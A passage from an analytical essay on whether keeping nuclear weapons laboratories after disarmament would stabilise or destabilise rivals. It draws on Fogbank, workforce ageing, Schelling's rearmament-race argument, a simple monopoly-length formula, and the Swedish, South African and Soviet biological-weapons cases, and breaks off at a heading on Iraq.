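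Los Alamos had also shaped the metal differently from Rocky Flats, which slightly changed how the pit behaved. The W88's margins were so small that this change raised doubts, and the United States no longer conducted the nuclear tests that could have settled them. The pit did not pass NNSA's quality review until 2007, 18 years after Rocky Flats closed. One expert told Ford that relearning the process after ten years had been very hard, and asked whether it could be done after 20 or 50.

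Lost skill explains only part of that delay, because the new facility also had to meet safety and environmental rules that Rocky Flats had not met.

The other well-known American case is Fogbank, a classified material in the W76 warhead. *Chasing Fogbank* (Desmond 2016) reports that the United States made the W76 for Trident missiles between 1978 and 1987. In 2000 NNSA began planning to refurbish the warhead and discovered that nobody could make Fogbank any more. The plant had closed, few records of the process existed, and almost everyone who understood it had retired or left. The agency built a new facility at Y-12, made small quantities elsewhere, and looked for a substitute in case both failed.

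The new Fogbank did not match the old. By 2007, when refurbishment was due to start, the problem had become a crisis. Scientists made acceptable material in 2008 but did not at first know what they had done right. They eventually found that the original process had accidentally introduced an impurity that improved the material. The modern process had removed that impurity, leaving the new Fogbank too pure to work properly, so workers now add it on purpose.

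Better records might not have prevented this. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s apparently did not know that the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded its importance or taught it to anyone. Only uninterrupted production would have been sure to preserve the impurity, and a laboratory that designs weapons without making them cannot keep production going.

Some advocates of the Reliable Replacement Warhead used the episode as evidence that the United States could not maintain its old warheads forever. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* replies that the government only had to give some priority to restarting production. NNSA called the new material "as good as, if not better than" the original in answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The success shows that a determined government can recover a lost process, but it took eight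 years from the start of planning, in a country that still had working laboratories, a large budget and surviving examples of the warhead. A disarmed state might have neither the budget nor the warheads, and might have no working laboratories either if it had closed them.

### A shrinking generation of testers

In the late 1990s Congress asked the Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999), led by the retired admiral Henry Chiles, to plan how the weapons complex would recruit and keep skilled staff. According to Ford, the commission found that 34 per cent of the complex's scientists and engineers were over 50, compared with 20 per cent of those in the country as a whole. At Los Alamos about 60 per cent of the weapons designners were between 50 and 65. Staff across the complex were retiring at a rate 60 to 150 per cent higher than in the general economy.

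In 2005 GAO reported that NNSA had depended on about 10,200 critically skilled workers in 2003. Of these, 37 per cent were older than 51, and the average retirement age was 60. In a later study, RAND still expected many people to leave the nuclear workforce soon.

There were never many weapons designers. One interviewee told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the United States had about 80 at the peak around 1976 and about 50 good ones in the late 1980s, while another put the late-1980s figure at about 70. There seems to be no public count of those still working who have designed a weapon and seen it tested, but their ages can be estimated. A physicist who joined a laboratory at 27 and had ten years' training by the last American test, in September 1992, would be about 71 now. One with five years' training by then would be about 66. Very few can remain on the permanent staff, though some retired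 designers still teach or advise.

A disarmed state would find it harder to replace its weapons scientists. Laboratory staff told Ford that good scientists came to weapons work because it was difficult and mattered to the country. After disarmament, a recruit would spend a career preparing for something the government hoped would never happen. Ford quotes a study of the American weapons complex, which found that when a facility shrinks, "the best leave first".

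### Archives, simulation and AI

The laboratories began writing down what they knew soon after testing stopped. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported on their Knowledge Preservation Project, an archive of scientific and engineering knowledge about American bombs. Los Alamos scientists warned that without it the country might be unable to maintain its stockpile in 10 or 20 years. Three decades later the laboratories still certify every warhead, which suggests either that the archive and new training worked or that the scientists overestimated the danger.

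The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2005) found that without tests, training became longer and more formal, and more of the knowledge was written down. Los Alamos set up a three-year course that admitted about a dozen people every two years. One of the course's teachers was a 67-year-old physicist who had headed the weapons design group around 1980, according to an article reposted by the Los Alamos Study Group, a watchdog organisation. Students could learn from an older designer's experience, but they could not test their own weapons to find out where they were wrong.

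Simulation gives designers some of this practice, and experiments correct parts of the simulation. But simulation can also make designers too confident. During a three-year test moratorium that began in 1958, they came to rely more on their codes, especially as senior staff left. One designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". When testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on many American weapons.

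Simulation codes are far better now than in 1958, and stockpile stewardship checks them against experiments that did not exist then. But the testing moratorium that began that year suggests that a laboratory can lose skill without its staff noticing. At a 1993 meeting of 22 current and retired Los Alamos staff, one participant expected no shortage of people willing to certify untested weapons. A retained laboratory might therefore continue to deter a rival, because both governments believed it could still design weapons, and then fail when its country tried to rearm.

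The laboratories are now trying to record more of the work automatically. In Roberts's 2025 edited volume, Kim Budil describes a "digital thread", a continuous digital record of a component from design through production. In one Livermore project, sensors on a machine recorded each part as workers made it, including any departure from the drawing. This could help with problems like Fogbank, because a sensor can record a detail that nobody thinks is important, if it measures the right thing. Budil also wants to use AI to control manufacturing and to speed up the move from simulation to finished part. Much of the hardware and software is not yet in place.

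MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that tacit knowledge was a major obstacle to putting human skill into a computer. That was a reasonable view in 1995, when many AI programs followed rules written by people. Current systems learn from examples, so they can pick up patterns that no expert has put into words. A newcomer might be able to use an AI model trained on old designs, test records and designers' notes to estimate how earlier designers would have judged a cracked part. Like human designers who have never seen a test, the model would be less dependable on a part unlike any in the records, and nobody could check its answer with a nuclear explosion.

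If AI preserved most of a designer's judgement, it would weaken both the case for closing laboratories and the case for keeping them. Closure would be easier to reverse, because a state could dismiss its designers and hide a copy of the model. The state could also rearm with fewer experts, so it would have less reason to keep employing them. This is speculation for now, since there is no public evidence that any team has used AI to recover a lost weapons skill.

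### Designs that are easy to rebuild

A state can also reduce the effect of forgetting by choosing a weapon that needs less skill. An American expert asked Ford whether the country wanted to be able to rebuild an F-22, an advanced fighter, "or just a biplane". Existing American warheads pack a large explosion into a small space, and some of Ford's interviewees doubted that people who had never built or tested one could reproduce it quickly. A state planning to rearm could instead prepare a heavier, more tolerant design while it still had experienced staff. Ford suggests it might produce simple weapons first and better ones later.

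Designing for a less capable factory has precedents. When Sandia took over production of a warhead component in the 1990s from a much larger plant in Florida, its engineers looked for a version that was easier to make. In 1999 the panel led by John Foster began calling for warheads that were sturdier and simpler to manufacture. *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank*, from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that the United States no longer needs complex two-stage weapons and that simpler ones would deter an attack.

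Designing a bomb for quick and easy production before disarming would make a hedge more reliable, but it would create political problems. The state would have to develop a new nuclear weapon, and perhaps test it, shortly before promising to give up nuclear weapons. A rival would notice that such a bomb is also well suited to cheating. The design would also undermine one argument for keeping the laboratory afterwards, because it would be meant for less experienced people to build. A small group that looked after the drawings and practised with a few non-nuclear parts might be enough.

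### If one side forgets faster

Skill would probably fade at different speeds in different countries. An authoritarian government could order weapons scientists to stay in their jobs, while a democracy would have to make the work attractive. Scientists in countries with simpler designs would have less to remember. Russia continually remakes its warheads, so it would begin disarmament with more people who had recently made one.

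Some supporters of disarmament welcome the idea that states would forget how to rearm, since each could give up its arsenal believing it could rebuild it, then slowly lose the ability to do so. Mazarr considers differences between countries "a rather easy problem to solve". He thinks a lead of a few hundred weapons would not let any side destroy its opponent's forces in a first strike.

Ford does not find this reassuring, because a few hundred weapons could matter enormously against a country that had only begun to rebuild. If a problem like Fogbank delayed one country's production for months or years, its rival might meanwhile have the only nuclear weapons in the world.

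The disagreement depends partly on the kind of hedge. Mazarr was considering states that stored their weapons as components. Loss of skill might leave one of them with fewer weapons than the other, but both would have some. If states kept only laboratories, the same loss could delay one state's first weapon. If two such states each expected to need five years, and one took eight because it could not reproduce an essential material, its rival would have a monopoly for three years. Ford's worry is therefore more serious when states keep only laboratories, unless both have a simple design that avoids such materials.

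States could try to keep their design skills equal by agreeing to have the same number of designers and run the same experiments. But inspectors can count staff much more easily than they can measure designers' judgement, and the 1958 moratorium suggests that even a laboratory's own managers may overrate that judgement. A government might learn how far its designers had fallen behind only after both sides had started to rearm.

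## Whether retained laboratories steady a crisis or start a race

The argument for keeping laboratories as a hedge is that no state will cheat if the others can rearm. But states that can rearm also have reason to fear being the last to do it, and in a crisis that fear could start the race the hedge was supposed to prevent. Strategists have argued about this since the early 1960s, and the answer depends heavily on how long rearming takes.

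### Schelling's nervous world

Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, says he found nothing in the new proposals for abolition about what would happen in a major war. No nuclear weapons existed in 1939, yet the United States invented, built and used them before the Second World War ended. In another such war, governments would already know how to build them. He thinks "having" the bomb is largely a matter of timing, and compares it to whether Switzerland has an army. It does not really have one, he says, but it could have one tomorrow if it decided to today. A disarmed country should therefore be judged by how many weapons it could build and how soon.

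If war between two former nuclear powers looks likely, each government has to assume that the other will start rebuilding its weapons, so it starts too. Schelling suggests several things that the first to finish might do, all of which it would call self-defence. It might use its first few weapons on the enemy's nuclear facilities while it built more and demanded surrender. It might threaten to use its weapons unless the enemy let in teams to find and dismantle its programme. Or it might attack the enemy's leaders.

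Governments would expect a race to rearm and prepare for it in peacetime. Schelling expects perhaps a dozen countries to have "hair-trigger mobilization plans", lists of targets in each other's territory, and regular drills. He supports deep cuts in existing arsenals, but not the last step to zero. By his count, there had been about eight wars since 1945 in which one side had nuclear weapons, and nobody had used them. He does not want to give up that record for a world in which every crisis might set off a race.

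Ford compares the danger to the outbreak of the First World War. Germany's war plan depended on achieving its main aims before Russia's slower army was ready, so once one power mobilised, the others felt they could not wait. Kahn similarly worried in 1960 that a state that gained a clear lead in rearming might decide to do the world "a great public service" by attacking its opponent before a balance of terror returned. Waltz, whom Ford also quotes, argued that large arsenals able to survive an attack had removed the temptation to move first, and that virtual arsenals would bring it back.

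Schelling counts expertise, staff and equipment as part of a country's capacity to rearm, and he thinks no agreement could remove that capacity everywhere. His essay is therefore an argument against eliminating nuclear weapons, whether or not countries keep their laboratories. The narrower question is whether keeping designers at work would make a race to rearm more likely, or more dangerous once it began.

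### How long one side would be alone

The most dangerous time in this scenario is when one state has weapons and its rival does not yet have any. A simple formula, offered only as an illustration, gives the length of that monopoly:

monopoly = rival's delay in noticing + rival's rebuilding time − starter's rebuilding time

Two states with virtual arsenals might need different times to rebuild, say six weeks for one and ten for the other. If the faster state starts and its rival notices two weeks later and starts at once, the faster state will have weapons in week 6 and the slower one in week 12, so for six weeks only the faster state will have them.

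If the slower state started first, its lead would be 2 + 6 − 10, or minus two weeks, so its rival would have weapons two weeks before it did. The slower state would therefore gain nothing by starting unless it could hide its work for more than four weeks.

An attack on the rival's facilities changes the result much more. If the faster state bombs them before the rival finishes and adds 20 weeks to the rival's work, its monopoly grows from 6 weeks to 26. That might be long enough to attack again and prevent the rival from ever catching up.

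Suppose that both states have only laboratories and need about two years, or 104 weeks, to build a first weapon. If nothing else changes, the state that starts first leads by only two weeks. The table compares this with some less reassuring cases. Its last column shows how much time the rival has between noticing the other state's effort and that state's first weapon.

| Case | Delay in noticing | Rival's rebuilding time | Starter's rebuilding time | Starter's monopoly | Warning |
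|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual arsenals, unequal speeds | 2 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| The same, with an attack on the rival | 2 | 30 | 6 | 26 | 4 |
| Laboratories only, equal speeds | 2 | 104 | 104 | 2 | 102 |
| The same, with an attack on the rival | 2 | 124 | 104 | 22 | 102 |
| Laboratories only, rival 20 per cent slower | 2 | 125 | 104 | 23 | 102 |
| Laboratories only, work hidden for six months | 26 | 104 | 104 | 26 | 78 |
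| Laboratories only, starter has a hidden stock | 0 | 104 | 0 | 104 | 0 |

All figures are in weeks.

Slow rearmament mainly gives governments time to respond. A government with four weeks' warning has little time to find out whether a suspicious exercise is real, whereas one with 102 weeks can send inspectors, complain, threaten sanctions and still begin rearming if the answers are bad. Schelling himself mentions one possible way out of a race, a hurried "rearmament agreement" in which all sides would build small deterrent forces under inspection. Diplomats could hardly negotiate that in a month, but they might in two years. Many wars would also end before either side had built a nuclear weapon.

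But slow rebuilding does not guarantee a short monopoly, because the monopoly's length depends on the difference between the two states' rebuilding times, which is likely to be larger when the work takes longer. A 20 per cent delay adds two weeks to a ten-week rebuild but about five months to a two-year one, and a problem like Fogbank could add more. Slow rebuilding also makes a hidden stock more valuable, because the cheat's rivals would take longer to catch up.

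A long warning is also less useful against some states than others. Ford cites the RAND researchers' view that outsiders could conceivably use conventional force to stop a country like North Korea from building a bomb, but could hardly do the same to China or Russia. If Russia cheated, its rivals would probably have to spend most of those 102 weeks rearming.

### Governments that do not want to know

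The delay in noticing a violation includes the time a government takes to accept what its inspectors tell it. David Kay, a former weapons inspector, thought that could take a long time. As Ford recounts, Kay pointed out that Allied inspectors had ignored German violations of the Treaty of Versailles between the wars, and that American officials had overlooked Chinese transfers of weapons technology in the 1990s. In both cases, admitting the violation would have forced governments into choices they wanted to avoid. After disarmament, admitting a violation would force them to decide whether to bring back nuclear weapons.

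Peter Wilson, one of the RAND researchers, added that an American president might hesitate to restart production if many other countries would follow. In the formula, each week of hesitation adds a week to the cheat's monopoly, whether rebuilding takes ten weeks or two years.

Hesitation would also prevent some races, since many alarms would be false. Governments with only laboratories could risk waiting a few weeks, because that would be a small part of the time every state needed to rearm. States with virtual arsenals would be under more pressure to act on poor evidence.

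### Whether the first to rearm would attack

Mazarr thought it "highly unlikely" that states would plan to fire weapons as soon as they had reassembled them. Ford is not convinced, because a government that saw a chance to stop its enemy from rearming might change its plans. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command systems, expected a race to become more stable once each side had some weapons on alert, because these would provide "ballast". Ford finds this an odd argument for disarmament, since it implies that existing weapons are more stabilizing than the ability to build them. Blair may be right about the later stages of a race, but his argument doesn't apply while only one side is armed.

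Bollfrass (*Freezer Burn, Part II*, 2009) argues that Schelling overrates what a few bombs can do. He says destroying cities has not won wars. In the American Civil War, the Union burned Atlanta and took Richmond, but the war ended only after Union troops surrounded the Confederate armies. He also expects governments to weigh the drawbacks of rearming, and he assumes that disarmed powers would have agreed on a quick conventional response to any country that cheated.

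This is a good answer to the idea that a dozen bombs could force a great power to surrender, but a weaker one to the idea that the first state to rearm would attack its rival's factories, because bombs are effective against a few large buildings. The promised conventional response is also uncertain, for the reason the RAND researchers gave.

The historical evidence is mixed. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet programme, although it had few weapons at first and did not know how soon the Soviet Union would succeed. But governments do sometimes attack a rival's programme before it has produced a weapon, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Schelling's claim that the urge to strike first "would dominate" is probably too strong, but governments would feel that urge, and more strongly during a war than in peacetime.

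Schell expected the defences in his plan to stop the winner of a race from exploiting its lead, because they would be tested and openly deployed while a cheat's force would be small and untested. Keith Payne, an American strategist, thought defences could also protect the facilities that other states needed to rearm. But a cheat could have defences too. If it could shoot down 20 missiles, and its rival could build two weapons a week, the rival would need ten more weeks before it could threaten to retaliate. Müller suggested limiting each country's defences so that they could stop far fewer missiles than the others could build together, which would work only if the others cooperated.

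### A competition to rearm faster

A race could begin long before any crisis, because states that relied on being able to rearm would each work to do it faster than their rivals. Waltz expected them to worry "incessantly" about falling behind.

Much of this work would take place in design laboratories. Mazarr mentioned modular warheads whose nuclear material would be easy to remove and put back, which would help greatly in a race. Kahn gave the example of the M-60 tank's turret, which was best cast in one piece, but only a few foundries could do that. A turret made in several pieces would be slightly worse, but many more foundries could cast the parts, so it would be better for a country that suddenly needed thousands. A laboratory could look for similar compromises in warheads. Kahn also noticed how tense a purely technical competition could be, since "a single experiment" might give one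 side a lead.

This is a stronger argument against laboratories than Schelling's, because it concerns what their staff would do. A laboratory that only preserved old designs would keep the time its country needed to rebuild weapons roughly constant. Work on faster assembly would shorten that time, and rivals would have to assume the work was succeeding even if it was not.

Ford thinks it would be almost impossible for states to agree to rebuild at the same speed, because speed depends on secret warhead designs, missiles, military procedures and even environmental law. Mazarr added that dictatorships might rearm faster than democracies, where legislatures could obstruct rearmament. Matching speeds also becomes harder with more countries. The nine that now have nuclear weapons form 36 pairs, each of which would have to be reasonably balanced. If 40 countries had a hedge, there would be 780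 pairs, and several countries might combine against one.

Brad Roberts worried about "wildfire" proliferation, in which countries strengthen their hedges because they see others doing so. Many countries already have civilian plants that would help them build weapons, so this could happen even if the former nuclear powers closed their laboratories. But if those powers kept large weapons laboratories, other countries would have a reason, or at least an excuse, to turn civilian skills into a deliberate hedge.

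Haste also causes accidents. Blair expected more mistakes from crews that had not recently mounted warheads on missiles. In 2007 an American bomber flew over the United States for several hours with cruise missiles that its crew did not know were nuclear-armed. An Air Force investigation linked this to declining attention to nuclear work since the Cold War ended. Crews that had spent decades without nuclear weapons would know even less about handling them.

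### Inspectors and attackers need the same map

Schell thought a disarmed state's ability to rearm had to survive an attack by whoever broke the agreement first. Otherwise, the hedge would encourage the attack it was meant to deter. Drell and Jeanloz were fairly unconcerned about this because engineers can now put equipment in deep tunnels.

Ford is more worried, because a state would have to protect a whole chain of facilities. To disable a missile on a submarine at sea, an attacker has to find the submarine. If the warhead is in one store, the missile in another and the submarine in port, the attacker can disable the weapon by destroying any one of them, or the roads and equipment that connect them. Schelling calls this a "perverse" kind of dispersal. Storing the parts separately gives an enemy more ways to stop all the weapons, unlike spreading out complete weapons, which makes them safer.

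The risk grows quickly with the number of facilities that rearming requires. Suppose a state needs five, and each has a 90 per cent chance of surviving an attack, independently of the others. The chance that all five survive is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. If the state builds two of each and needs only one, the chance that at least one of each pair survives is 99 per cent, and the chance that the state can still rearm is about 95 per cent.

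Duplicate facilities cost money, and the United States has been getting rid of them. Ford reports that it had 15 weapons sites in 1980 and eight by 2005. American weapons designers and engineers told him that even a simple conventional attack on the Pantex assembly plant would cripple the whole complex at once.

Duplicates also make inspection harder. Inspectors cannot confirm that a facility complies with the rules unless they know where it is, and anyone who sees their reports will also learn its location. Mazarr admitted that verification and survival "trade off fairly directly" and that there might be no solution.

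In the monopoly formula, inspection shortens the delay in noticing but may make an attack more damaging. Suppose two states need equal time to rebuild. Without inspectors, a state takes eight weeks to notice that its rival is rearming, and an attack adds five weeks to its own rebuilding because the attacker knows only some of its sites. The rival's monopoly lasts 13 weeks. With inspectors, the state notices in two weeks, but an attack on its published sites adds 20 weeks, so the monopoly lasts 22. If tunnels and duplicate facilities limit the added time to five weeks, the monopoly lasts only seven. Inspection therefore works best when facilities are hard to destroy, but a state that builds spare plants underground will look as if it is preparing to cheat. Ford describes the likely result as a vicious circle, since poor verification makes states want bigger hedges, and bigger hedges are harder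 to verify.

This conflict affects laboratories less than factories. The locations of Los Alamos and Sarov are already well known, so inspectors would reveal little by visiting them. Designers can leave in a crisis, and staff can copy files in advance, although they can't move a large X-ray machine for hydrodynamic experiments. But an attacker could wait, because a state with only a laboratory would have to build a factory, and the unfinished factory would be an easy target for months or years.

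### A proposal for stable infrastructure

The most detailed attempt to design a weapons complex that would not alarm rivals came from inside the American nuclear establishment. In *The US nuclear weapon infrastructure and a stable global nuclear weapons regime*, a Los Alamos paper that gives only its authors' views, Immele and Wagner (2009) build on "virtual deployment", a 1990 idea that Wagner had helped to develop. They want each country to arrange its laboratories and factories so that political tension does not lead to a production race and then to arsenals that tempt somebody to strike first.

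They think the most dangerous combination is a small arsenal and a large capacity to build more. If two countries each have 100 weapons and can each make 500 a year, a six-month head start gives one of them 350 weapons against the other's 100. A large arsenal with almost no factories could also be unstable, because its owner could not replace a type of weapon that failed. They therefore propose three tests for a weapons complex. It should be able to respond to real problems, it should be smaller than its owner might like, and other countries should be able to check its size.

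Immele and Wagner apply these tests to plutonium pits and choose a capacity of about 50 a year for an American stockpile of 1,500 warheads. With 200 to 400 warheads of each type, the United States could replace a faulty type in four to eight years, while doubling the stockpile would take 30 years. Inspectors walking through the plant could confirm that it was too small to make more than about 100 pits a year, and even at that rate doubling would take 15 years. Immele and Wagner see little point in reducing capacity to ten pits a year, because any plutonium research building could probably make that many and rivals would assume that it did.

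Immele and Wagner worried most about the old components stored at Pantex, which had 65 bays where technicians could work on nuclear weapons. They estimated that Pantex could reassemble more than 1,000 warheads a year, enough to double a stockpile of 1,500 in about 18 months, and wanted to cut that capacity to about 100 a year. They thought other countries must find it far more worrying than a new pit factory. It was also harder to inspect, because nobody had a good way to count classified components without revealing secrets or helping terrorists.

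Immele and Wagner separate laboratory work that rivals can see from work that they cannot. A rival cannot check whether designers are doing calculations, so it will assume they are, and a country that gave up these calculations would gain little trust. Preparing a design for production is much easier to see, at least in the United States, because the laboratory has to work with factories and the armed forces. They suggest that a country could show restraint by not preparing unusual new designs for production. They would continue some experiments and prototypes to understand bombs that terrorists might build.

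They also want the laboratories to do more work outside weapons design. Staff would develop ways to detect smuggled nuclear material, verify disarmament and protect reactor fuel, and would use the laboratories' computers to study subjects such as the climate. As arsenals shrank, more of the laboratories' effort would move into this work, much of it open to foreign scientists. Such openness has some precedent. In 1999 the head of Tomsk-7, a Russian nuclear complex, visited the plutonium building at Los Alamos, where staff had covered the most sensitive equipment.

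Foreign colleagues might notice if the people they worked with suddenly disappeared into secret projects. But giving the laboratories wider missions would also preserve a large staff who could return to weapons work, and a rival might reasonably see the missions as a way to fund that work. The laboratories would also gain money and a reason to exist after their main job had shrunk. That does not make the proposal wrong, but someone else should decide how many weapons designers the new missions need.

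The proposal is more useful for a small arsenal than for zero. Production slow enough to take 30 years to double a stockpile of 1,500 would still give a country with no weapons 50 of them in one year. Immele and Wagner acknowledge that zero is a special case that needs more study. At very low numbers, they expect 50 to 100 existing weapons to make up for differences between countries' factories, but at zero no weapons would remain to do this. Their plan thus leads to something close to what Schelling preferred, with fewer weapons and slower factories but no final step to zero.

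American policy has since moved away from their idea of restraint, towards higher pit production and new designs.

### The features of a steadier hedge

Whether a hedge steadies a crisis depends mostly on five features, and a laboratory does better on some of them than on others.

| Feature | Stored components | Working factory and nuclear material | Laboratory only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days or weeks, with little time to check an alarm | Weeks or months | Probably years |
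| Symmetry | Fairly easy to set by counting parts | Depends on the size of each factory | Hard to measure, and small differences can cost months |
| Visibility | Stores are easy to inspect, but parts are easy to hide | Inspectors can measure capacity | Calculations are invisible, but a new factory is not |
| Survivability | A few stores could be easy targets | Plants are fixed and hard to replace | People and files can move, but a new factory is exposed |
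| Separation of design from production | None | Depends on how closely laboratory and factory work together | Complete, if the laboratory has no production line |

Separating designers from factories and plutonium probably matters most, because it makes rearmament slower and easier to see. Their government would have to obtain both before it could rearm, and other countries would have a reasonable chance of seeing it do so. The work they can't see would then matter less. Los Alamos does not meet this condition today, because it also makes plutonium pits.

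Symmetry is the hardest to achieve, and it depends on much more than the laboratories. A civilian plutonium plant or a few hidden warheads would put one state far ahead of the rest. Laboratories are therefore likely to steady a crisis only if the agreement also controls factories and nuclear material in every country that could build a bomb, and inspectors can be fairly sure that nobody has kept any weapons.

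## How rivals have read laboratories kept after a weapon was given up

No large nuclear power has disarmed, so nobody knows how Russia would react if the United States gave up its arsenal but kept Los Alamos, or how the United States would react if Russia did the same with Sarov. But several countries have given up a weapon, or a programme to build one, while some of the people who worked on it stayed in their jobs. Other governments then had to judge why those people were still employed. They were sometimes right, but they misjudged Iraq, and that mistake helped to start a war.

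### Sweden's protection research

A few weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Sweden's military leaders asked the new National Defence Research Establishment (FOA) to report on nuclear weapons. FOA carried out five main studies of how Sweden could build them, the last in 1965. Its larger task was research on protecting the country from nuclear attack. The two overlapped, because calculating what a bomb does to a shelter requires understanding the bomb. Research on protection let Tage Erlander, prime minister from 1946 to 1969, postpone the decision while keeping the option to build a bomb. He wanted one at first but changed his mind after about ten years of study and debate.

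Jonter (2010) concludes in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* that by 1968 Sweden could have produced weapons within a few years. He attributes the decision to stop to public opposition, American pressure, stronger international norms and the needs of civilian nuclear power, which conflicted with keeping a weapons option. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and FOA's work in the field continued on a smaller scale until 1972.

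The Swedish public knew that FOA did protection research, but not the details. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects civilian nuclear activity, could check Sweden's nuclear material but not FOA's calculations. As far as is publicly known, no rival government treated the institute as cover for a bomb. A Swedish magazine, *Ny Teknik*, did claim in 1985 that weapons research had continued under the name of protection, but a government inquiry largely rejected the charge.

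In 2000, Sweden ratified an agreement that gave the IAEA wider powers of inspection. Before these took effect, the Swedish nuclear regulator took the unusual step of hiring a historian to investigate the country's old weapons research (Jonter 2002, *Nuclear Weapons Research in Sweden*). The agreement did not require this investigation, which gave inspectors a history to compare with whatever they found.

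### South Africa's bombs and its bomb makers

President F. W. de Klerk ordered the destruction of South Africa's six nuclear weapons and a partly built seventh on 26 February 1990, according to NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*. The work was done in secret, and staff cleaned one room until its radioactivity was no higher than normal. An official of Armscor, the state arms company, said they wanted it clean enough to plausibly deny that the programme existed, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and the first IAEA team arrived in November. Inspectors worked there for 16 months before De Klerk revealed the former arsenal in March 1993.

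By then officials had shredded most of the classified documents. South African History Online puts the number at about 12,000 and reports the later explanation that the government wanted to stop any successor from rebuilding the technology. The shredding also destroyed evidence that could have supported the government's story.

Some people doubted that story at first. The African National Congress, which would win the country's first democratic election a year later, said it would not believe that South Africa's "hands are clean" until there was full disclosure of the weapons, the uranium and any foreign help. The Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs* also quotes the foreign minister, Pik Botha, as saying, "What we did, we did on our own. And we destroyed it."

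Inspectors could test this claim. They visited the programme's sites between April and August 1993. A technical history from SIPRI (2020), the Stockholm peace research institute, covers an explosives plant, the test site, the enrichment buildings and the hidden facility where Armscor made the bombs. Inspectors could also compare the enrichment plant's output with the uranium South Africa declared, to see whether enough was missing for another bomb. The IAEA confirmed that the programme was gone. South Africa kept the uranium, under inspection (Carnegie Endowment, 2004). Later foreign concern was mostly about this uranium, which President Obama unsuccessfully asked South Africa to give up.

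There seems to be no full official account of what became of South Africa's weapons specialists. Some dismissed workers reportedly threatened in 1994 to reveal secrets unless they received more severance pay. A decade later, police found that engineers in the country had been making parts of a uranium enrichment plant for Libya, working for A. Q. Khan's smuggling network. Courts convicted two of them, Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges, whose company had earlier supplied South Africa's own enrichment programme. Both were contractors rather than bomb designers, so any plan to monitor former staff would have to cover suppliers too. Rivals were right that South Africa had disarmed, but the skills later used for Libya were in a private firm that no government had regarded as a retained laboratory.

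### Fort Detrick and Biopreparat

By the late 1960s both the United States and the Soviet Union had advanced biological weapons. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes an American complex that included a research laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and an open-air test site in Utah. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced these weapons, arranged to dispose of the stocks, and limited research to defensive measures such as immunisation. He visited Fort Detrick in October 1971 to announce its conversion into a cancer research centre, according to a Nixon Library archive guide (2023). The army kept a medical institute at the base to work on vaccines and treatments.

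Defensive work of this kind is hard to tell from weapons work. To test a vaccine against anthrax, scientists need anthrax, and they may need to find out how it spreads through the air.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972. Britain's draft would have banned research and provided for on-site inspection. According to CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, the text that the Americans and Soviets agreed left out both. Each side could therefore keep defensive laboratories that the other could not inspect.

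The Soviet leadership had already decided to cheat, having approved a huge expansion of its offensive programme at the end of 1971. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, divided among the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and a new, nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Biopreparat's institutes did some real medical work, which made the cover more convincing.

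Western governments became suspicious after an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The West did not learn the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The American and British governments complained formally the following May. According to CISSM (2013), Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior Biopreparat official later known as Ken Alibek, brought the draft Soviet reply to the foreign ministry. The deputy minister, Viktor Karpov, told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true," but handled the reply anyway.

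The record still has gaps. Much of it comes from former Biopreparat staff, and the National Defense University says even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about the highest-level decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes a judgement that the most important facilities are still closed to outsiders.

Soviet officials misread Fort Detrick. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports on a history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who found that American intelligence had spread false stories about a continuing secret programme. These stories undermined Nixon's effort to show the world that Fort Detrick had become a cancer laboratory. At the least, they seem to have led the Soviet Union to make more of an anthrax weapon. Leitenberg told Congress in 2014, based on interviews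 with former officials and scientists, that the stories did not influence the original decision to break the treaty. Both findings can be true, since a government that has already decided to cheat may cheat more because of what it believes about its rival.

Soviet suspicion had a little truth in it. In 1975 a Senate committee found that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order to destroy such stocks. In 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant for growing microbes. Officials called both projects defensive. Neither amounted to an arsenal. When Alibekov toured Fort Detrick and other American sites with a Soviet team in December 1991, he concluded that the United States had no offensive programme, and he emigrated there the next year.

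Rivals were still making accusations in 2022, when Russia asked the United Nations Security Council to investigate laboratories in Ukraine that had received American money. Some of that money came through programmes that grew out of the post-Soviet effort to find peaceful work for weapons scientists. Only China voted with Russia. Whether or not Russia believed the charge, it used foreign help in converting a laboratory as grounds for an accusation.

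Of these cases, the biological one looks most like a world after nuclear disarmament, because two great powers promised to give up the same weapon and both kept experts. The American ability to rearm did not deter the Soviet Union. One reason is that the United States had nuclear weapons, so it was unlikely to answer a biological programme with one of its own. Another is that the full violation went unnoticed for about 18 years, counting from the Soviet decision in 1971 to Pasechnik's defection.

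### Iraq's idle nuclear teams

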